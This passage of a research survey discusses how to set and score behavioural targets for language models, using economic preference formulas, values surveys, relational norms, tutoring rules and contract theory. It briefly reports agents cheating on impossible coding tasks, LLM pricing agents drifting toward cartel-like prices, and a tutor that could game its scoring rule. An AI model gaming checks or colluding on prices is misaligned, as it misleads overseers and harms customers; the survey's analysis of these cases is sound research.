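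Lu and colleagues also fitted the agents' choices to a broader formula that included a penalty for ending up ahead of the other player. The estimated $\kappa$ was 0.41 for the moral agent, close to its target of 0.5, and 0.17 for the rational agent, whose target was 0. Both agents kept part of GPT-4o's original penalty for being ahead, which neither set of examples was meant to teach.

Prompting alone worked worse than training. When GPT-4o was told to be purely self-interested, it still answered cooperation with cooperation almost every time. However, the prompts described the preferences in words and left out the formula, and the required answer was too short to include any reasoning. A fairer comparison would give the prompted model the formula and let it work through the calculation.

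Training may not have been necessary to produce selfish preferences. Without this training, o3-mini came much closer to homo economicus than the model trained for that purpose.

### Driverless cars

The next test used dilemmas that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2016, in which a driverless car must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. The two trained agents and the original GPT-4o always judged swerving to be the moral choice, while 74 to 79% of people did.

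They differed when asked to imagine themselves in the car with a family member or a coworker, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each type of car:

| Type of car and companion | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
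| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the rational agent's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the buyer dies in both cases if the car swerves, so a purely self-interested buyer should want the car that protects passengers, whoever else is inside. The rational agent almost never favored that car. The moral agent's ratings were steady, but GPT-4o's were nearly as steady before training.

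The formulas also require payoffs, which the dilemmas don't provide. To derive a prediction, researchers would first have to put a value on the passenger's life and decide whether a relative's death counts as a loss to the buyer.

### Prices in a simulated market

The pricing test does have payoffs. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 dollar each to make. In each round they set prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, and firm $i$ sells

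$$q_i = \frac{100\,w_i}{1+w_1+w_2}, \qquad w_i = e^{4(2-p_i)}$$

where $w_i$ measures how attractive firm $i$'s product is at its price. The firm's profit is $(p_i-1)q_i$. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist controlling both would charge 1.93, which raises their combined profit from 44.6 to 67.5 at the customers' expense.

Two copies of the same agent played three 300-round games with each of two prompts. The "collusive" prompt told them to maximise long-run profit and avoid anything that would undermine it, but did not mention cooperation between firms. The "competitive" prompt also encouraged risky experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

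| Agents | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both trained pairs charged less than GPT-4o. When a moral agent faced a rational one, prices were about 1.66 to 1.68 with the collusive prompt and 1.48 to 1.49 with the competitive prompt. Three runs per condition are too few to be confident about the smaller differences.

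Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula for those preferences implies higher prices. A Kantian firm considers what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price, which favors the price a cartel would choose. If both firms apply the formula with $\kappa = 0.5$ in a single round, they settle on a price of about 1.71, well above the competitive price of 1.47. The moral agents charged less than 1.71 with either prompt.

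The agents' prices are good for customers, but they aren't evidence that the agents learned the target preference. Customers don't appear in the formula, so an agent that followed it perfectly could have been worse for them. The word "moral" may have made the prices look like evidence because we expect a moral firm to care about its customers.

### Safety benchmarks

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other behaviour, so Lu and colleagues also ran standard safety tests. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for the fine-tuned model. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, it rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Factual accuracy hardly changed (0.36 and 0.37).

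These results are reassuring about side effects, but it's unclear why solving 400 games would make a model so much harder to manipulate. The experiment didn't include a control copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 400 problems unrelated to preferences, such as arithmetic. If that copy's score rose as much, the improvement would come from the training format, not economic theory. The trained model also scored 0.97 on BBQ's ambiguous questions, though Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score reflects reasoning more than bias.

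### A target drawn from value theory

Surveys can describe most people's values, even though those values can't be written as a formula for playing games. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 0 to 1 on Schwartz's ten types of value.

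Earlier studies usually gave each model a single profile, its average score on each value. Zhang and colleagues instead asked every question in 625 contexts, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. They then compared the whole distribution of a model's scores with the distribution in a human population. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance. For a single value, with both distributions assumed to be bell-shaped, it is

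$$W = \sqrt{(\mu_m-\mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_m-\sigma_h)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for model and human. Suppose people's scores for tradition average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same profile as the population, but its distance is 0.15 because it lacks the population's variety. The full version covers all ten values and the correlations between them.

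The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their closest country. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country. However, about 92% of the squared distance came from differences in averages, so comparing single profiles would also have found most of the gap. Variation among the people of a country is also a different kind of variation from that of one model across contexts.

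Converting answers to values is a weaker part of the method. Five language models decided which values each question measures, and a majority vote settled disagreements. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which in Schwartz's theory concerns the welfare of people close to us, seems a more obvious choice. Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right, and a developer who trained a model toward a target measured this way would build the mistake into the model's values.

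### Choosing how to change a value

Zhang and colleagues describe a model's values as the result of its training, the prompt and any reasoning before the answer. This suggests three ways to change those values, and further pre-training is a fourth. To fine-tune a model, they built pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the one closer to the target distribution. A developer can save money by using the cheapest method that shifts a value by more than a set threshold.

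They predicted the cheapest sufficient method for each of the ten values in two small models, then checked the predictions on a second dataset:

| Cheapest sufficient method | Predicted cases | Cases on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 2 |
| Further pre-training | 1 | 1 |

The predictions were right in 14 of the 20 cases, but a developer who always chose a prompt would have been right in 17. The results therefore don't yet show that the framework would let developers skip trying a prompt first. Further pre-training was also the default when nothing else worked, so the one correct prediction in that row doesn't show that further pre-training would have worked.

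A value that crosses the threshold has moved but may not have reached its target. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues set targets of 0.85 or 0.15 for individual values and report that the models moved in the intended direction while their other values changed little.

### Who chooses the target?

The main benefit of a formal target is that people can check it. The problems with the ultimatum offers and the moral agents' prices are visible only because the formula gives a definite answer. People can also use the formula to find mistakes in the training material, which they could not do with a vague instruction to "be ethical". For example, the published template for the moral agent's reasoning uses the wrong condition for cooperating after a defection. It counts the moral benefit when the agent would itself have cooperated first, but two such agents would never reach a defection.

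But having a formula for a preference isn't a reason to train a model on it. Alger and Weibull showed that evolution can favour a mixture of selfishness and morality when people's preferences are private, which may explain why people have such preferences but doesn't mean that a pricing agent should. Copying people doesn't settle which preferences to choose either. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that their participants combined a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead of others, behind them, or both, and the average estimate of $\kappa$ was 0.10, far below the 0.5 in the training data. Developers using World Values Survey data face a similar choice, since they could aim for the average of one country, the variety of the whole world, or neither.

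The choice also depends on whom the agent serves. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) takes the individual user's attitude to risk as the target, which makes sense for an investment adviser because the user bears the losses. A shop's pricing agent, however, affects customers who have no say in its training. The shop might choose homo moralis because it leads to cartel-like prices, and a regulator might prefer homo economicus to avoid them.

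Whichever target they choose, developers will have to repeat the tests on current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its choices before training tell us little about other models, since even o3-mini, from the same company, chose very differently. Zhang and colleagues found that values shifted between successive versions of the same model family. Instruction tuning also moved some models toward the human average and others away from it. The same 400 examples could therefore have a different effect on a newer model, or no effect if it already behaves the way they teach.

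## Social roles, contracts and institutions as standards for model behaviour

Developers can use the duties of a social role as a standard for a model, without writing a formula for its preferences. People judge a teacher, a friend or an employee by such duties and rarely calculate payoffs. Psychologists who study relationships and economists who study contracts have theories about how such duties work and what happens when nobody has spelled them out.

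### Four functions of a relationship

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, apply a theory of human relationships, the Relational Norms model, to AI. According to the theory, people expect each type of relationship to serve some of these functions and to avoid others:

- **Care:** meeting another person's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return.
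- **Transaction:** exchanging benefits while keeping track of who owes what.
- **Hierarchy:** coordinating when one person has authority over the other.
- **Mating:** forming and keeping sexual or romantic bonds.

Most relationships combine several functions. Parents owe young children care and also have authority over them. Close friends owe each other care but usually avoid keeping track of favours. The same act can therefore be acceptable in one relationship and wrong in another. A parent who doesn't feed a hungry child does something terrible, while a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay may do nothing wrong.

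Earp and colleagues studied relationships between people and report that, in US samples, these expectations predicted moral judgements of actions within a relationship better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

### A tutor and a companion

Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. They suggest that this would be a fault in a mental health screener but might be reasonable in a maths tutor. That seems too lenient, because the user also says they don't know what to do anymore, and a human teacher who heard this and changed the subject would be neglecting the pupil. Elsewhere, Earp and colleagues allow an AI tutor to give limited emotional support as long as it doesn't become a friend. Applied to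 the same message, the theory suggests roughly the following:

| | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Limited | Strong |
| Hierarchy | Some, over the lesson | Little or none |
| Transaction | Somebody pays for lessons | Friends don't charge, but the company might |
| Mating | Ruled out | Ruled out for a friend, but not for a romantic companion |
| Suitable reply | Respond kindly, suggest someone who can help, and offer to stop the lesson | Ask what has happened, listen, and help the user find support |

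Some messages require a tutor to stop teaching for a moment. *AROMA* (2026) points out that people shift roles as a conversation changes, while a model typically gets one fixed role from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. In *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), an audit of AI support for caregivers, changing the assigned role changed the models' language and the kinds of risk in their replies. But a change in language doesn't show that a model has met the duties of its role.

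Other difficulties arise because one party is an AI. Earp and colleagues assume that current systems aren't conscious and have no welfare of their own, so only the human can be cared for. An AI companion also never gets tired, which may make human friends seem inattentive by comparison.

The company that provides the AI is a third party to the relationship. Parents who hire a nanny normally want what is good for the child, but an AI company may profit when a lonely user keeps talking. It can also change the relationship suddenly. After an update to the companion app Replika, its chatbots stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users were distressed.

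### Scoring a tutor

When a student asks for the answer to a maths problem, a good teacher will sometimes refuse, because the student will learn more by working it out. As a requirement for an LLM tutor, this might read: "Do not supply the answer or the decisive step before the student has produced it, unless the lesson calls for a worked solution." The exception is necessary because the same text can be a violation in one part of a lesson and appropriate in another, as *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) explains.

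To score the requirement, a judge could answer three yes-or-no questions about each tutor message $t$, with 1 for yes:

$$v_t = d_t\,(1-s_t)\,(1-a_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is whether the message discloses the answer or the decisive step, $s_t$ is whether the student had already produced it, and $a_t$ is whether the lesson authorises a worked solution. The tutor fails if $v_t$ is 1 for any message. Suppose the problem is to solve $x^2 + 5x = 0$, with no worked solution authorised:

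| Tutor's message | Student's work so far | $v_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| "The solutions are 0 and −5." | None | 1 |
| "What do you get when you factor out $x$?" | None | 1 |
| "What do the two terms have in common?" | None | 0 |
| "Yes, factoring out $x$ works." | Has factored out $x$ | 0 |

The second row is debatable. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) counts a question as disclosure if it names the key step. This follows a distinction in research on maths teaching between funnelling students to an answer and focusing their own thinking. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) permits questions and hints that don't reveal the answer, so it might accept the same message. A tutor's score can therefore depend on which account of good teaching the researchers chose.

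*The Assistance Dilemma* uses its rule for both training and scoring. A model judges each conversation three times, and the majority verdict forms part of the tutor's reward. A rule like this needs a second measure, because a tutor that answered every message with "Keep trying" would always pass. Developers could check whether students can later solve similar problems on their own.

### Scoring a conversation partner

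In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned a whole code of conduct into a benchmark. They wrote the code after consulting psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, who work to prevent harm to users of online services. One rule is that a model must not present itself as a source of comfort or a replacement for human relationships when a user is distressed.

Huang and colleagues tested 26 models with 3,147 checks for violations of the code. On average, the models violated the requirement about human relationships in 63% of the relevant checks. Across all requirements, Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, 13.8%. Extended reasoning before answering didn't reduce violations. These figures don't estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use, because each check covers a requirement that at least one of three older models had violated in reply to the same message.

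The requirement also conflicts with the companion's role in the earlier table, since a good friend offers comfort. Huang and colleagues treat their requirements as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play, but it's unclear whether downloading a companion app counts as such an override.

### Hidden information and unwritten terms

Principal-agent theory studies situations in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, and the agent knows things the principal doesn't. For example, before hiring, an employer can't see how able or honest a candidate is. Economists call these traits hidden characteristics. After hiring, the employer can't see everything the employee does, which economists call hidden action.

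*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies this theory to organisations that adopt language models. The first two rows below show what this approach would mean for a company that offers an AI tutor. The third concerns incomplete contracts, which are agreements that don't cover every situation.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden characteristics | The company can't tell whether a model tends to give answers away. | Read the developer's documentation and test results, then try the model on difficult requests. |
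| Hidden action | The company can't read every lesson. | Reward good tutoring in training, and have a second model check the tutor's messages. |
| Unwritten terms | "Never give the answer" doesn't cover a student who wants to check finished work. | Explain the purpose of the rule, say what takes priority, and give the model a way to ask or report a problem. |

Kaltenpoth and Müller did not test their recommendations, which they drew from earlier literature reviews. They see no agency problem directly related to alignment in the first stage of adoption, when the organisation defines its task. But this is often when an organisation leaves the gaps that cause problems later.

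*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) explains why such gaps are unavoidable. It describes a contract with a model as an action together with a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving output $y$ to prompt $x$. A complete contract would specify the action and reward for every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every case, some outcomes are hard to verify, and drafting is expensive.

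Developers often estimate the reward from people's choices between two replies:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If one reply has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. The estimated reward function gives a number to every possible reply, including kinds that no rater has seen. If raters happened to prefer long answers, the model may learn to write long answers even when they don't help.

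Ozer and Nti's impossible coding tasks were incomplete contracts in this sense, and the agents stopped cheating once the instructions covered the conflict. Gomez's reporting tool also helped, and it doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular fault. Both experiments support the advice in the table's last row, though neither tested contract theory.

### Filling the gaps with norms

People fill many of the gaps in their agreements with shared norms. An employment contract doesn't specify how formal an email should be, so a new employee learns this by watching colleagues. Stańczak and colleagues want models to develop this ability, which they call normative competence.

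In an experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two other models discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others answered only "No response.", so it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

A record of earlier discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped, but the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model used for the component. The newcomer also copied habits that the group didn't enforce, even when Wynn and colleagues penalised this. In one case the group required only one symbol, but the inferred rule also included a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

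Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary norms so that the models couldn't rely on their training data. Models may do better with familiar norms, such as those of an office. *LoSoNA* (2026) used more natural group conversations. Models followed the local norm 33.2% of the time on average, and 46.1% when the prompt told them to pay attention to norms. The benchmark has only 38 scenarios, but the results suggest that developers should write down any norm that matters.

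### Where the contract analogy fails

Training changes the model itself, whereas an employment contract changes what a person gains from an action. Kaltenpoth and Müller compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a bonus for good work. But an employee who loses a bonus may go back to old habits. A model usually keeps its trained habits after the rewards stop, so in this respect training is more like an upbringing than a salary. If a developer rewarded the wrong thing, cancelling the reward won't fix the problem, and the developer has to retrain the model or constrain it in some other way.

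Principal-agent theory also normally assumes that agents have their own interests before they enter a contract. An employee may avoid work because effort is unpleasant, but a model has no obvious equivalent. Stańczak and colleagues describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract, where rejection means that it doesn't converge on the desired output. Such a training failure has little in common with a person turning down a job. The advice about testing and monitoring still applies despite these objections, because it requires only that the developer can't see everything about the model.

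A model may also have several principals with different interests. A student using an AI tutor might want the answer, while the school wants the student to learn and the company wants to keep its customers. Stańczak and colleagues suggest using welfare economics to balance the interests of different groups. Suppose one version of the tutor scores 95 for students who are fluent in English and 40 for those still learning it, and another version scores 70 and 60. Neither is better for both groups. Adding the scores favours the first version (135 to 130). Multiplying them favours the second (4,200 to 3,800), and so does comparing only the scores of the worse-off group (60 to 40). All three rules are known in economics, but choosing between them is a moral decision.

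Stańczak and colleagues also draw on law and politics. One example is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Their article is a position paper and doesn't test whether ideas from these fields improve alignment.

### Behaviour, norm and population

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, found that researchers often leave such choices unstated. They reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment and labelled the behaviour each was trying to achieve, using its title and abstract. The most common label was "underspecified". They recommend stating which behaviour a project targets, which norm or value makes that behaviour desirable, and whose judgements count. The two requirements discussed above would look like this:

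| | Tutor | Conversation partner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour targeted | Doesn't disclose the decisive step too early | Doesn't offer itself as a replacement for people |
| Norm invoked | Teachers should let students do the important thinking | Chatbots should protect relationships between people |
| Whose judgement | Researchers in maths education | Psychologists, safety practitioners and the code's authors |
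| Who has to live with it | Students | Users, including lonely ones |

In both columns, the people who set the standard are not the people who have to live with it. Researchers could ask students and users of AI companions whether they accept the norms, and compare the answers across countries. Dönmez and Falenska did not test whether specifying a project this way makes models behave better.

### From what people expect to what a model should do

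A theory that describes people's expectations doesn't show that those expectations are right. Some people may expect an assistant to have a woman's voice and a deferential manner, but that is no reason to build one that way. Earp and colleagues state that their theory is not an ethical one, and Dönmez and Falenska say that social science can't settle which norms should govern a system.

One reply is that expectations matter morally because people rely on them. A user who confides in a companion can be hurt if it suddenly behaves like a sales assistant. This is a reason to meet people's expectations of AI, which sometimes differ from their expectations of each other. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 US adults about seven relationships, either between two people or between a person and a superintelligent AI ten years from now.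 Participants often rejected norms of care and romance for AI that they endorsed for human friends and partners. In nearly all the relationships, they wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the AI was the teacher.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the tutoring rule, because if a student has as much authority as the tutor, it's unclear why the tutor may withhold an answer the student demands. As a possible solution, Earp and colleagues suggest letting competent users agree in advance that an AI may sometimes override them. For example, a student could accept the tutoring rule at the start of a course and still feel frustrated by it the night before an exam.

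Sometimes there are no settled expectations to appeal to. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) were unsure what is acceptable in a relationship with an AI, including whether it is ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at once. Companies also shape what users expect, so a company could create an expectation and then cite it as a justification.

Stańczak and colleagues appeal to legitimacy instead. They want the people a model affects to help decide what it should do, and to revise those decisions as their values change. For example, a school could let teachers, parents and students decide together when the tutor may reveal an answer. Those who disagreed would at least have had a say, which they wouldn't if the company decided alone. But a fair procedure can still produce a bad rule, and somebody has to decide who takes part.

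The most direct reply is to state the missing moral premise and argue for it. A developer might argue that a tutor should help students learn even when they would rather finish quickly. If students learn less when the tutor supplies the decisive step, the developer can conclude that the tutor should withhold it. Researchers can test whether students learn less, but the claim about what a tutor should do for students is a value judgement that people can dispute. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* similarly recommends that researchers first measure the norms people apply to AI and then ask whether people should apply them.

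Explicit arguments can also lead to standards that users wouldn't choose. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) discusses proposals that assistants should benefit their users, support their growth and respect their autonomy. It adds that users should be accountable to ethical norms, because an assistant that tolerates anything could reinforce habits that harm other people. An assistant built on this principle might object when a user asks for help humiliating a colleague. Surveying users' expectations would be a poor way to decide whether it should object, because the survey would leave out the colleague.
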